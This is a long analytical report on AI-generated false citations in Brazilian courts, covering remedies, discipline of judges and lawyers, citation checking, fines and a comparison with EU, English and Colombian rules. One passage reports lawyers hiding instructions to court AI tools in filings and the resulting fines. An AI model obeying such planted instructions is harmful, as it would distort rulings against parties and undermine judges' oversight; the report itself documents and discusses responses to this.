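The restored conviction in Minas Gerais suggests that a motion for clarification can sometimes do far more than correct a minor error. The press called the prosecutors' filing an appeal, but it was probably such a motion, because an ordinary appeal against a state appellate chamber's decision would have gone to a higher court.

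An appeal suits errors that affect the reasoning or the evidence, because different judges review the case. They can reject the false precedent and then uphold the judgment for a better reason, reverse it, or annul it. Renato can ask for annulment for lack of reasons in the appeal itself, without starting a separate proceeding.

If Renato discovers the false citation a year after the case has ended, his position is much worse. An action to set aside a final judgment (*ação rescisória*) requires a ground such as a manifest violation of the law or a factual error evident from the case file. An invented precedent doesn't meet either test by itself, because the judgment may still apply the law correctly. This action isn't available against small claims judgments.

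### When a false precedent should undo a judgment

A court can test a judgment by reading it without the false precedent. If the remaining reasons support the result and answer the arguments that could have changed it, the court should correct the citation and leave the result in place.

Suppose the judgment in Renato's case also quotes a lease clause that makes the tenant pay for repainting, explains why the clause is valid, and relies on photographs of damaged walls. The false precedent only repeats the point about the clause. Annulling the judgment would mean more months of litigation and probably the same result.

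Suppose Renato had argued that the marks on the walls were normal wear, and the judge rejected the argument only because of the invented decision. The judgment then contains no valid reason for rejecting an argument that could have won him the case. The judge must consider the argument properly, and the outcome may change.

If the false precedent is the only legal basis for letting the landlord keep the deposit, the judgment shouldn't stand as written. But the landlord may still deserve to win under a statute the judge didn't mention, and an appellate court can supply that reason if both sides have had a chance to address it. Under the Code, a court also shouldn't annul a decision when it can decide the merits in favour of the party who would benefit from the annulment. So if Renato is right about normal wear, the appellate court should order the landlord to return the deposit rather than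 annul the judgment.

Sometimes only part of the result depends on the false citation. An invented decision that awards 10,000 reais in a similar dispute could inflate Renato's damages without affecting whether he is entitled to any. The court can then recalculate the amount and leave the rest of the judgment unchanged.

The same test applies to facts. If the judgment with the foreign witnesses summarised the right testimony under the wrong names, replacing the names would have been enough. If the testimony itself came from another case, the judge had relied on evidence that wasn't in the file and needed to weigh the real evidence again. It isn't clear from Galf's source which of these happened.

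There is an argument for annulling every judgment that contains an invented precedent. One false citation suggests that nobody checked the others, and annulment would give judges a strong reason to check. If a judge didn't look up the precedent, the parties may also doubt that the judge read their evidence.

Automatically annulling a judgment over a false citation would mostly harm the winning party, who may have had nothing to do with the error. It would also give the losing party a reason to search for any defective citation, however minor, to gain time. A better rule would require a full check of the judgment. The court would open every other precedent cited, compare the main facts with the case file and state that it had done so. It would annul the judgment only if the remaining reasons failed, and the oversight office could deal with the judge's conduct separately.

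### Disciplining the judge

Renato cannot get his deposit back by complaining to a local or national judicial oversight office. In a decision of 12 November 2024, the CNJ told a complainant who alleged an error in judging to use the remedies in procedural law, because its own powers are administrative (CNJ, 2024).

This protects judicial independence. If losing parties could have judges punished for reading a lease differently from them, judges would have a reason to favour whoever was most likely to complain.

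There are exceptions for decisions that are plainly absurd in law (*teratologia*) or that use judicial power for an improper purpose. The Attorney General's office (AGU) relied on the first in its *Pedido de Providências*, a petition to the Council about the Minas Gerais acquittal, arguing that the judges had knowingly invented an exception to an unambiguous criminal statute. It also cited a case in which the Council censured a judge for granting permits for illegal child labour, so the content of decisions can occasionally lead to a penalty.

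The petition bases its argument for discipline on the law rather than on the ChatGPT instruction. The national oversight office had already opened its own sealed proceeding over the acquittal. Particle News reports that the Council later suspended the reporting judge and is investigating separate allegations of sexual abuse. The suspension is therefore not evidence of how the Council punishes careless use of AI.

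For most AI errors, a complaint has a better chance if it concerns the judge's conduct rather than the result. If a judge misunderstood a lease, that is a matter for appeal. A complaint about conduct could allege that the judge signed 40 judgments citing decisions that don't exist, and so failed to do the checking that Resolution 615 requires. It could also present evidence that the judge's office uploaded sealed files to a private chatbot. A complainant will rarely have the prompts or the log, but an oversight office can ask the court for them.

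According to a July 2026 bulletin by the CNJ, the national office can act directly when a single judge at the local court shelved the complaint. When a panel shelved it, acquitted the accused judge or imposed a penalty, anyone seeking a disciplinary review by the Council has one year to request it. The Council doesn't normally intervene while a local disciplinary case is still open.

Under the national statute on the judiciary, a negligent trial judge can receive a warning, or a censure if the negligence is repeated or more serious. Neither penalty applies to appellate judges, so an oversight office that finds a few unchecked citations in an appellate ruling has no equally mild formal penalty to impose. In an August 2026 bulletin, the CNJ announced new rules on penalties for serious misconduct, but a single careless citation is unlikely to count as serious.

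An oversight office should be more lenient with a judge who promptly corrects and reports an error than with one who hides it. The Blumenau correction, for example, took about three hours. If the penalty were the same for a quickly corrected error as for a concealed one, judges would have less reason to look for mistakes in their own work. Repeated false citations deserve less leniency, because the first one should have prompted the judge to change how their own office checks its drafts.

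### Errors that nobody finds

Known cases overrepresent errors that are easy to see. Anyone who opened the Blumenau order could spot the words "Copilot said:", and the Federal District judgment had a notice in red that AI had been used. A party can recognise a stranger's name among the witnesses. Invented or distorted precedents and missing evidence are much less likely to be noticed.

The winning party gains nothing by reporting a false citation in the judgment. The losing party may not have the money to appeal, and in small claims courts people can bring low-value cases without a lawyer but need one to appeal. Motta reported that few judges routinely disclose AI use, so most losing parties have no particular reason to suspect it.

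Inspections can find errors that the parties miss, as they did in Maranhão after a judge's output jumped. But an office that makes a few errors a month at its normal pace wouldn't attract the same attention. Courts send failure reports to the AI Committee, but nobody has to publish them, so they don't provide a public count.

The five cases show that AI errors have reached signed decisions in federal and state courts, at trial and on appeal. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, so they don't show whether such errors are more common in Minas Gerais than in Bahia, or whether the rate has risen since 2023. More reports in 2026 could reflect more errors, more use of AI or more journalists looking for errors.

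The Council could estimate the share of judgments that contain a false citation by drawing 2,000 judgments at random and having people check every citation. If 20 contained a false one, the rate would be about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 31,000 of the 20.62 million cases that state courts decided in 2025.

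The sample should include judgments from before 2022, because lawyers and clerks miscited precedents long before chatbots. Comparing the two periods would roughly show how much AI has added to the problem, especially if the checkers separated decisions that don't exist from real ones that a judge misread. Software could look up each case number in every new judgment in the courts' databases. It would catch the decision that Renato's lawyer couldn't find, but a person would still have to read the real decisions to check whether the judge had misread them.

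## Checking AI-assisted filings and punishing false citations

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for every citation in it, including any supplied by a chatbot. Resolution 615 doesn't cover lawyers' filings, so the rules come from the Code of Civil Procedure, the federal statute on the legal profession and the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB).

The Bar's São Paulo branch found that 77% of lawyers use AI tools and that 91% see an improvement in the technical quality of their work, according to Correio Braziliense's *O futuro da Justiça pode ser tecnológico, mas precisa continuar humano* (2026). The second figure measures lawyers' impressions, and an invented precedent can seem like an improvement to a lawyer who hasn't checked it.

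### What the Bar asks of lawyers

The main professional text on generative AI is *Recomendação n. 001/2024*, which the Federal Council of the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) approved on 11 November 2024. It deals mostly with confidentiality, verification and client consent.

Suppose the state of Tocantins sues Lúcia's bakery for 50,000 reais in unpaid tax, and the court attaches her delivery van as security. After she pays the debt, the state asks the court to keep the van as security for a second tax suit against her. Her lawyer, Caio, wants to use a chatbot to help him oppose the request.

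Caio must protect professional secrecy and take special care with details that could identify Lúcia. He should choose a service that protects what he enters and lets him exclude it from AI training, and check what the privacy policy allows the company to share. He can ask about attached vehicles without naming her. Uploading her bank statements would require much more care, but the Recommendation doesn't prohibit it. Judges face a stricter rule and must anonymise confidential files or otherwise protect them effectively.

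Before filing, a lawyer must fully review everything the AI produced and may not rely on it alone. On paper, this duty is stricter than the judge's duty of review, which has no set standard of thoroughness. Partners and managers in law firms must also write a policy on AI, train their staff and monitor compliance, including by interns and non-lawyer assistants.

The rules on consent are the most burdensome. Before using AI, Caio must get Lúcia's signature on a plainly written document that explains the purpose, the benefits and limits, the risks, the security measures and the possibility of human review. If she refuses, he must respect that and tell her how else he can defend her. He must keep the document until his work for her ends.

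This applies at any stage, including legal research. Read literally, it means Caio needs a signature before he asks a chatbot to find three precedents, while the judge can have AI draft the ruling on Lúcia's van without telling her.

### How binding the Recommendation is

The text is inconsistent about whether it is binding. Its opening clause only recommends that lawyers consider the guidelines, but a later clause calls the consent document obligatory.

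The inconsistency comes from combining two drafts, as the rapporteur's opinion by Caputo Neto (2024) in *Proposição n. 49.0000.2024.007325-9/COP* shows. In July 2024, the Bar's observatory on cybersecurity and AI proposed a text asking lawyers to be transparent with clients. Carlos José Santos da Silva, a federal councillor from São Paulo, then suggested the clauses on signed consent, full review before filing and partners' duties, which the Federal Council added to the original. One of his clauses still refers to the text as a "provimento", the Bar's term for a binding general rule.

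The title and opening clause of the guidelines are a better indication of how binding they are than a leftover word. A lawyer who skips the consent form probably can't be disciplined for that alone. But several of the guidelines restate existing duties, such as professional secrecy and honesty towards the court, and the Bar can enforce those whatever tool the lawyer used.

Menna Barreto (2025), a member of the Federal Council's AI commission, takes a stricter view in *Uso ético da IA pelo advogado na prática jurídica*, treating a failure to notify the client as a breach of an express provision. Her argument that the Bar's Code of Ethics applies to the misuse of AI is better supported.

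The Bar's state branches have since offered mostly education and advice. The ethics tribunal in Goiás set up a training programme on the professional use of AI through OAB/GO's *Resolução nº 03/2025-TED* (2025), and the Rio de Janeiro branch published a guide, OAB/RJ's *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*. There was apparently still no binding national rule in late November 2026, when the Bar's president, Beto Simonetti, predicted that AI in legal practice would be regulated, as reported in Tarde's *Presidente da OAB prevê regulamentação da IA e uso da ferramenta* (2026).

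That rule may ask less of lawyers than the Recommendation does. The Bar, Stanford University and the Brazilian institute IDP surveyed 18,668 lawyers, then invited some of them to read opposing arguments and debate the proposals. Lopes (2026), in *Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA*, reports the first results:

| Proposal | Support before debate | Support after debate |
|---|---|---|
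| Tell the client when AI influences filings, strategy or the handling of data in outside systems | 48.7% | 37.0% |
| Put data protection and secrecy clauses in contracts with digital platforms, or hold the lawyer liable | 79.4% | 51.5% |
| Store data from court cases in Brazil | 54.0% | 42.7% |

Support for telling the client rose in the control group, which didn't debate, so the debate itself seems to have changed people's minds, perhaps because it made them think about the paperwork.

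The levels of support are less reliable than the changes in support. The organisers sent the questionnaire to about 250,000 lawyers and roughly 7% answered, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Lawyers also have a stake in the answer, and Lúcia might feel differently about whether Caio should tell her.

### Checking a citation

Suppose the chatbot tells Caio that the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has ruled on a case like Lúcia's, in special appeal REsp 2.128.507-TO. He should check four things before citing it.

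1. **Does it exist?** He searches for the number in the court's own case-law database, to which the bulletins of STJ link directly. A second chatbot doesn't count as a check. If the search returns nothing, he tries the court's case records, because a case-law search can miss some decisions. If he still finds nothing, he leaves the citation out.
2. **Do the details match?** He compares the number, state, reporting justice, panel, vote and date. The STJ bulletin that summarises this appeal attributes it to Justice Gurgel de Faria and the First Panel, which decided it unanimously on 23 May 2024. If the chatbot named another justice, Caio should suspect the rest of its answer too.
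3. **Does it say that?** He opens the full decision, searches for any words he plans to quote and reads the facts. In this appeal, a state tax suit had ended because the debtor paid, and the court held that the judge couldn't transfer the attached asset to another collection suit. It helps Lúcia because she has paid. It would be much less useful to a client who still owed the money.
4. **Is it still good law?** He looks for a later appeal in the same case, newer decisions on the same point and any numbered theme that covers it.

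The fourth check is the easiest to forget, because an outdated decision passes the other three. STJ's bulletin on binding precedents (2026) lists questions that the court has agreed to settle but hasn't yet decided. On 19 February 2026, for example, the court took up Theme 1408, on whether a union can bring a collective suit over certain federal education funds. A lawyer who cites an older ruling on that question should tell the judge that a binding decision is pending. For constitutional questions, TJRJ's *Boletim do Conhecimento* (2026) links to the Supreme Court's pages for individual cases and themes.

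Readers can detect many invented citations before searching for the case, because Brazilian case numbers contain two check digits. The Council's national format gives a sequence number, the check digits, the year, the branch of the judiciary, the court and the office where the case began. In 0002062-61.2025.8.16.0019, for example, the 8 means a state court and the 16 means Paraná.

To test the check digits, 61, a reader removes them, writes the other digits in order and adds two zeros, which gives 00020622025816001900. Dividing this by 97 leaves a remainder of 37, and 98 minus 37 is 61, so the number is well formed. If a model picks the check digits at random, they will be right only about one time in a hundred. But the test doesn't work for short appeal numbers like the one Caio has, and it can't catch a real number attached to the wrong case.

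Caio may need five minutes to check each citation, or 80 minutes for a filing with 16. He could save most of that time by citing only the three decisions that matter.

### From filing to explanation

The opposing lawyer has the best reason to check a citation, but the judge's office often finds errors first. Some errors are obvious. Menna Barreto lists filings that cited imaginary judges, altered the text of a binding Supreme Court precedent or still carried the AI tool's watermark.

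Justice Rogerio Schietti Cruz of the Superior Court of Justice found errors in all 16 case citations in a habeas corpus petition, according to Correio da Manhã's *STJ identifica citações falsas de IA em habeas corpus* (2026). The defence had filed the petition for a client held before trial on a drug charge in Ituiutaba, Minas Gerais. It named the wrong reporting justice or panel for some decisions and quoted passages that others didn't contain.

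Schietti asked the lawyer whether he had used AI. The lawyer admitted "occasional" use but said he had reviewed the material before filing it. Schietti didn't accept this, because the petition consisted almost entirely of precedents and didn't connect them to the client's case. He wrote that using AI isn't wrong in itself, but that lawyers must still check what they sign.

He examined the merits anyway because the client was in custody, and refused to release him. He also asked the Bar to assess the lawyer's conduct. Correio da Manhã doesn't report a fine.

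Judges should hear the lawyer before punishing a false citation, because the Code of Civil Procedure generally forbids them to decide on a ground that the parties haven't had a chance to address. The lawyer's explanation can also show whether the error came from mistyping a case number or from filing a petition that nobody checked. Lawyers who promptly correct an error deserve some leniency, just as judges do.

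Schietti was also right to examine the merits. Rejecting the petition for its false citations could have kept the client in custody because of a mistake he had no way to catch.

### Articles 77 to 81 and the size of the fine

Brazil has no special penalty for false citations by AI. Judges use the Code's general rules on honest litigation.

| Article | Rule | Use against a false citation |
|---|---|---|
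| 77 | Parties and lawyers must state the facts truthfully and not make claims they know to be baseless | Sets the duty of honesty |
| 78 | Nobody may use offensive language in the case | None |
| 79 | A claimant, defendant or intervener who litigates in bad faith pays damages | Makes the party liable |
| 80 | Seven kinds of conduct count as bad faith, including altering the facts and acting recklessly | Recklessness usually fits best |
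| 81 | The judge imposes a fine, plus compensation and the other side's legal fees and expenses | Sets the amount |

Article 77 sets a separate fine of up to 20% of the value of the case for disobeying court orders or unlawfully altering disputed property. A false citation is neither, and the article exempts lawyers from that fine anyway.

A precedent is a source of law, not a fact of the case, so inventing one doesn't clearly "alter the facts" under Article 80. The Bar's Recommendation takes a broader view and applies the duty of truthfulness to case law found with AI. A judge who relies on recklessness instead doesn't have to decide whether a precedent is a fact, but still has to explain why the error was more than ordinary carelessness, because courts don't presume bad faith. One wrong date among ten good citations wouldn't be enough to show recklessness, but 16 defective citations out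 of 16 probably would.

The fine must be more than 1% and less than 10% of the inflation-adjusted value of the case. The table shows the range for Lúcia's case, valued at 50,000 reais, with and without an assumed adjustment of 6%.

| Rate | No adjustment | After a 6% adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | More than 500 reais | More than 530 reais |
| 2% | 1,000 reais | 1,060 reais |
| 5% | 2,500 reais | 2,650 reais |
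| Upper limit | Less than 5,000 reais | Less than 5,300 reais |

The fine goes to the other side, here the state of Tocantins. The state could also seek separate compensation, for example if its lawyers spent a day looking for decisions that don't exist. If the value of the case is negligible or impossible to estimate, the judge can instead set a fine of up to ten times the monthly minimum wage.

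By October 2025, fines in AI cases ranged from 2% to 10% of the claim's adjusted value, as Menna Barreto reports, and one sanction came to 20 minimum wages. The 10% fine and the 20-wage sanction both look vulnerable on appeal. Article 81 requires a fine to be below 10% and sets an alternative limit of 10 minimum wages, although the court that imposed 20 may have combined several penalties.

### Who pays, the lawyer or the client

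If a lawyer cites an invented decision, any fine for bad-faith litigation under the Code of Civil Procedure falls on the client, because Article 79 covers only claimants, defendants and interveners. The statute on the legal profession makes a lawyer jointly liable for reckless litigation only if the lawyer and client colluded to harm the other side, which must be established in a separate lawsuit. The Superior Court of Justice has therefore repeatedly rejected bad-faith fines imposed on lawyers in the case where the misconduct occurred.

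The regional labour court in Sergipe followed this approach in August 2026, when it fined a company whose lawyer had used AI and invented precedents (Souto, 2026, *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais*). Labour law has its own provisions on bad faith, which set the same range of fines and also focus on the parties.

Other judges have fined the lawyers who signed the filings as well as their clients, according to Menna Barreto. *Quando a inteligência artificial erra, quem responde é o advogado* (2026), a column in Estado de Minas, also holds the lawyer responsible for non-existent precedents, though a lawyer can be responsible to the client and the Bar without owing this fine.

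In 2026 courts also found filings with hidden instructions to court AI tools, and the Council approved a protocol in response, as Galf reported in June. Two of those cases led to personal fines. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer 5,000 reais, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026). In Paraíba, an appellate judge refused an urgent request to suspend fines of 32,800 reais on another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). These are weak precedents for punishing false citations, because hiding an instruction is deliberate, whereas lawyers who trust a chatbot usually file false citations by mistake. The Paraíba ruling was also provisional.

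In a speech as the Bar's president, Simonetti (2025) listed a ban on judges fining lawyers among the Bar's achievements. He was probably referring to a December 2023 law that abolished a fine on criminal defence lawyers who abandon a case. That law doesn't settle who pays the penalty for bad faith in a civil suit.

There are good reasons to want the lawyer to pay. Caio could have checked the citation in five minutes, while Lúcia couldn't reasonably have been expected to check it and may not even know that he used AI. She can sue him to recover the money, but few people would start a second lawsuit over 2,500 reais.

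The Bar's concern is also serious. A judge who can fine a lawyer on the spot could use that power against one who is merely persistent or annoying. The fine can also set lawyer and client against each other, since Caio's best defence might be that Lúcia supplied the citation. And because Caio isn't a party to the case, he may have had no proper chance to defend himself.

Under current law, fining the lawyer in the same case is riskier than fining the client, but fining a client who knew nothing is unfair, though lawful. Congress could fix this with a narrow exception that lets judges fine a lawyer for citing a decision that doesn't exist, after written notice and time to respond, and lets the lawyer appeal separately from the client. It is easy to prove whether a decision exists, so judges would have little room to use this power against lawyers for other reasons. Until Congress acts, a judge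 who believes the client was unaware can set a fine near the 1% minimum and refer the lawyer to the Bar.

### Six decisions from 2023 to 2026

| Court and date | Problem | Fine | Referral to the Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior Electoral Court, April 2023 | A lawyer used a conversation with ChatGPT to support a request | 2,604 reais, on the lawyer | Unconfirmed |
| Supreme Court, Complaint 78.890, by May 2025 | The justice couldn't find the decisions cited | Bad-faith fine, amount unconfirmed | Yes, federal and Bahia |
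| Superior Court of Justice, REsp 2207929/MG, by May 2025 | Non-existent precedents | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| State court of Paraná, 2025 | 43 false precedents in one appeal | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Superior Court of Justice, habeas corpus, by May 2026 | Errors in all 16 citations | None reported | Yes |
| Regional labour court of Sergipe, August 2026 | Invented precedents | On the client company, amount unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

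The 2023 case is an early example of punishment for using AI in a filing, but a false citation wasn't the reason for it. The lawyer wanted to join a case against former president Jair Bolsonaro as a friend of the court. He was acting for himself, so the court didn't have to decide whether to fine him or a client.

In Complaint 78.890, Justice Cristiano Zanin notified the Bar's Federal Council and its Bahia branch, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). Such a complaint asks the Supreme Court to enforce its own rulings against a lower court. If those rulings are invented, the request has no basis, whereas an ordinary appeal that cites invented rulings might still succeed under a statute.

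The fine did not suit the habeas corpus case because such a petition has no monetary value from which to take a percentage. Fining a detained client for his lawyer's citations would also make little sense, so referral to the Bar was the more suitable response.

No exact national count of false citations has been confirmed. Menna Barreto had found "dozens" of cases of AI misuse by lawyers by October 2025 and names 13 courts, from the Supreme Court to a civil court in Caucaia, Ceará. The list includes four of the country's five highest courts, but it covers more than invented precedents and leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. If one in 10,000 of the new cases that state courts received in 2025 began with a false citation, there would have been about 2,000 such cases that year.

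### What the Bar has done with the referrals

Judges have referred lawyers to several state branches of the Bar. No final disciplinary penalty for a false citation from AI is confirmed.

The Bar may already have acted against some lawyers without the public knowing. Disciplinary cases are confidential until they end, and the Bar can turn a censure into a private warning that doesn't appear on the lawyer's record. But penalties that stay private do little to deter other lawyers.

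The statute also fits this kind of error badly. It provides for censure when a lawyer distorts a judgment to confuse an opponent or deceive the judge, but a lawyer who believed the chatbot had no such purpose. If a lawyer's repeated errors show professional incompetence, the Bar can suspend the lawyer until they pass new qualifying exams, but a single bad petition doesn't count as repeated errors. Breach of the Code of Ethics, which also leads to censure, is probably the easiest charge to prove.

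The Bar can act quickly when it considers the conduct serious. In June 2026, its Rondônia branch provisionally suspended a lawyer in a case about hidden instructions, while stressing that the suspension was not a final judgment (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). That month, a judge in Tocantins pointed to a lawyer's use of AI and asked for punishment, and the state's Bar requested a copy of the decision, according to RedeTV!'s *Julgador aponta uso de inteligência artificial e pede punição a advogado* (2026). The Tocantins lawyer's exact fault and the outcome are unconfirmed.

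Without naming anyone, the Bar could publish each year how many referrals for false citations it received, how many it closed, what penalties it imposed and how long cases took on average. Lawyers would then know whether an invented precedent usually leads to a warning, a censure or no penalty.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

There is no good evidence that penalties have deterred false citations. A petition with 16 defective citations still reached the Superior Court of Justice a year after the Supreme Court's 2025 case. Sergipe's labour court was already on Menna Barreto's list in October 2025 and imposed another fine in August 2026.

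These cases don't show that sanctions failed, either. As with errors in judgments, the number of known cases also depends on how much people use AI and how closely others check.

By a rough calculation, the fine alone may be too weak. Suppose Caio's time is worth 150 reais an hour, so checking 16 citations costs him 200 reais. If one citation is false and the court has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing it and imposing a 2,500-real fine, the expected fine is 125 reais. Caio's expected cost is even lower if Lúcia pays the fine. A lawyer who thought only about the fine would skip the check, though Caio also has reason to protect his reputation and avoid losing Lúcia's case.

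Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected fine to 250 reais, more than the cost of checking. This would probably be better than a larger fine, which would fall hardest on the few who are caught, and often on their clients.

Courts could check the citations in filings fairly cheaply by automatically looking up case numbers when a lawyer uploads a filing, using the same look-up that would help with judgments. The lawyer could then correct any number the system couldn't find before the filing reached the judge. The system should warn lawyers without blocking the filing, because a database can be incomplete and the filing may be due that night.

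Introducing the warning first in a randomly chosen half of a state's civil courts would also help answer the question about sanctions. If the rate of false citations fell only where lawyers received the warning, better checking would explain the drop. If it fell equally in both halves, possible explanations would include publicity about fines and better AI tools.

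## What other countries can copy and under what conditions

Brazil's National Council of Justice wrote detailed, binding rules on AI for the courts it oversees. The European Union covers court AI in a general law, the AI Act. Senior judges in England and Wales have issued guidance, and Colombia's judicial council adopted rules after a Constitutional Court ruling in 2024. The table compares the four systems as of December 2026.

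| | Brazil | European Union | England and Wales | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on all courts except the Supreme Court | Binding law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Guidance without penalties | Binding on judges and staff |
| Classification | Tools: prohibited, high-risk or low-risk | Tools: prohibited, high-risk or neither | Tasks: useful or not recommended | Tasks: three groups needing different degrees of care |
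| Private chatbots | Allowed under conditions if the court has no suitable tool | No special rule for judges | Public information only | Judges should avoid free versions |
| Disclosure in decisions | The judge's choice | A duty to inform people about high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No general duty | Required, including the prompts |
| Supervision | AI Committee and the Council | National authorities outside the courts | Senior judges | The judicial council's IT unit |

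### Legal force and dates

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but its main duties for court AI haven't started. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Some existing systems have longer, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

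The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay, in its preamble, to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. Brazil kept its deadline even though its AI Committee had been working for less than six months. A country that copies Brazil should publish common tests before setting the deadline.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, clerks and other support staff. The government leaves the subject to the judges. In *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, justice minister Levitt (2025) points out that the judiciary is independent and has its own procedures and policies.

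Colombia's rules grew out of a case in which a mother sued a health insurer over her son's care and a labour judge used ChatGPT in the appeal ruling, as the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *ABC Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) explains. The Constitutional Court held that AI cannot replace the judge and that anyone using it in court must meet duties of transparency, responsibility and data protection, according to the Corte Constitucional's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024). The court left the detailed guidelines to the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which adopted them in December 2024 in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024).

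### Which tools count as high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk list, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to particular facts. It leaves out purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases. A tool on the list can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished.

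The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples, which the table sets beside Brazil's categories.

| Task | Brazil | EU, following the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | Low-risk | Ancillary, not high-risk |
| Transcribing hearings | Low-risk | Not high-risk |
| Sorting new claims by subject | Low-risk | Exempt |
| Recommending whether to admit a case | Not expressly listed | High-risk |
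| Finding precedents from the facts and suggesting how they apply | Low-risk for finding them, high-risk for conclusions | High-risk |
| Drafting a judgment | Disputed | High-risk |

Brazilian and EU rules differ most on drafting. Brazilian courts can argue that a draft judgment is low-risk because a judge supervises and finalises it. In the EU, human involvement doesn't remove a system from the high-risk group, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. Tools like Galileu, which drafts labour judgments in Rio Grande do Sul, and Logos, which analyses whether an appeal is admissible, would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU.

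The Commission also assesses linked functions together. If a tool groups similar claims, searches past decisions and proposes text for the judgment, the whole tool is high-risk because its combined output can influence the result, even though grouping alone would be exempt. Brazil could copy this approach to stop courts from dividing a drafting tool into parts and labelling each one low-risk.

These examples come from draft guidelines that the European Commission presented on 19 May 2026, with no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges.

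Colombia, like England and Wales, classifies uses of AI by task rather than by tool. Under the English guidance, judges may find AI useful for summaries, emails and presentations, but it isn't recommended for legal research or legal analysis, partly because public chatbots didn't produce convincing legal reasoning. That assessment dates from October 2025, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

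Colombia lets judges use AI for administrative work such as translation. They must review the results in detail when they use it to find case law or draft procedural orders. When they use it to summarise testimony or help with the reasons for a decision, they must take special care over transparency and privacy. They may not use it to assess evidence or solve legal problems. As in Brazil, these categories are hard to separate, because a summary of testimony can already contain an assessment of it. But sorting uses by task is practical for a court without technical staff, since nobody has to examine the software first.

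### Private chatbots and disclosure

English judges may use public chatbots, but they must treat anything they enter as published. This is much simpler than Brazil's rules on anonymising files. A judge with a sealed custody case doesn't have to work out whether a detail such as a bridge collapse identifies the family, because the judge can't enter the file in the first place.

Judges in England and Wales have a private AI tool that the judiciary did not have to build. *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that Microsoft's Copilot Chat arrived on all judicial devices as part of an ordinary software update.

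In Colombia, judges should avoid free chatbots and keep personal data out of any tool that retains, shares or trains on it. Judges' own tools may not replace those that the judicial council provides. The EU AI Act has no equivalent rule for judges, and a general chatbot is hard to classify under it because its categories depend on the provider's intended purpose. National bodies can fill the gap, as Spain's judicial council did with Instruction 2/2026. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, discuss how the instruction separates support for judges from uses that would hand over the judging.

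Colombia has the strictest disclosure rule. When AI affects a substantive decision, the judge must name the tool, model and company, give the date, explain the use and include the prompts. The judge must also mark any text the tool produced, for example with quotation marks or bold type. Under this rule, Osvaldo, the Brazilian retiree whose judge used AI to summarise his file, would have seen from the prompts that the clerk had asked only for evidence favouring the bank.

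That rule hasn't prevented serious errors. In 2025 an appeals court in Sincelejo ended a debt case and supported its ruling with a passage it attributed to a real Supreme Court decision, as the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025) records. The Supreme Court found that the quotations didn't exist and annulled the ruling in November 2025, according to Marcasur's *A Historic Turning Point* (2025). The disclosure rule was already in force by then, but it is unconfirmed whether the appeals court used AI or declared it.

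In another Colombian case, the defence found a draft conviction in the electronic case file before the trial had ended. The draft contained an assessment of the evidence, an 18-year sentence and signs of AI use. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the Supreme Court ruled that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection. The electronic file showed that someone had drafted the conviction before closing arguments, which a statement about AI in the final judgment might not have revealed. This is a good argument for recording when each draft appears.

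### Who supervises

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities such as data protection regulators will be responsible for supervision, but they may not interfere with judicial work. This gives the EU an outside check that Brazil lacks. In England and Wales, a judge who accidentally discloses confidential information reports it to a senior judge and the Judicial Office, but the guidance does not set up audits or a register.

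Colombia's judicial council relies on its IT unit to survey users, study AI tools and report on how courts use them, but the unit has no express power to order a judge to stop using a tool. Ceballos (2026), in *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la inteligencia artificial*, reports that the national judicial discipline commission, which handles discipline separately, has also set limits on AI use.

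### The Oxford analysis

Ferrari's analysis, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice published in December 2025, makes the fullest case for Brazil as a model. She concludes that other countries can learn from the five choices she examines: combining court tools with private subscriptions, making judges fully liable, requiring training, protecting data, and logging AI use while leaving disclosure optional. She doesn't assess the register, the banned uses or the AI Committee.

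She is a federal judge who uses AI every day, so she knows how the rules fit a judge's work. But the rules had been in force for only about five months when she wrote, and her main evidence was the number of people using ChatJT, the labour courts' assistant. She explains why the choices are reasonable more than she shows whether they work.

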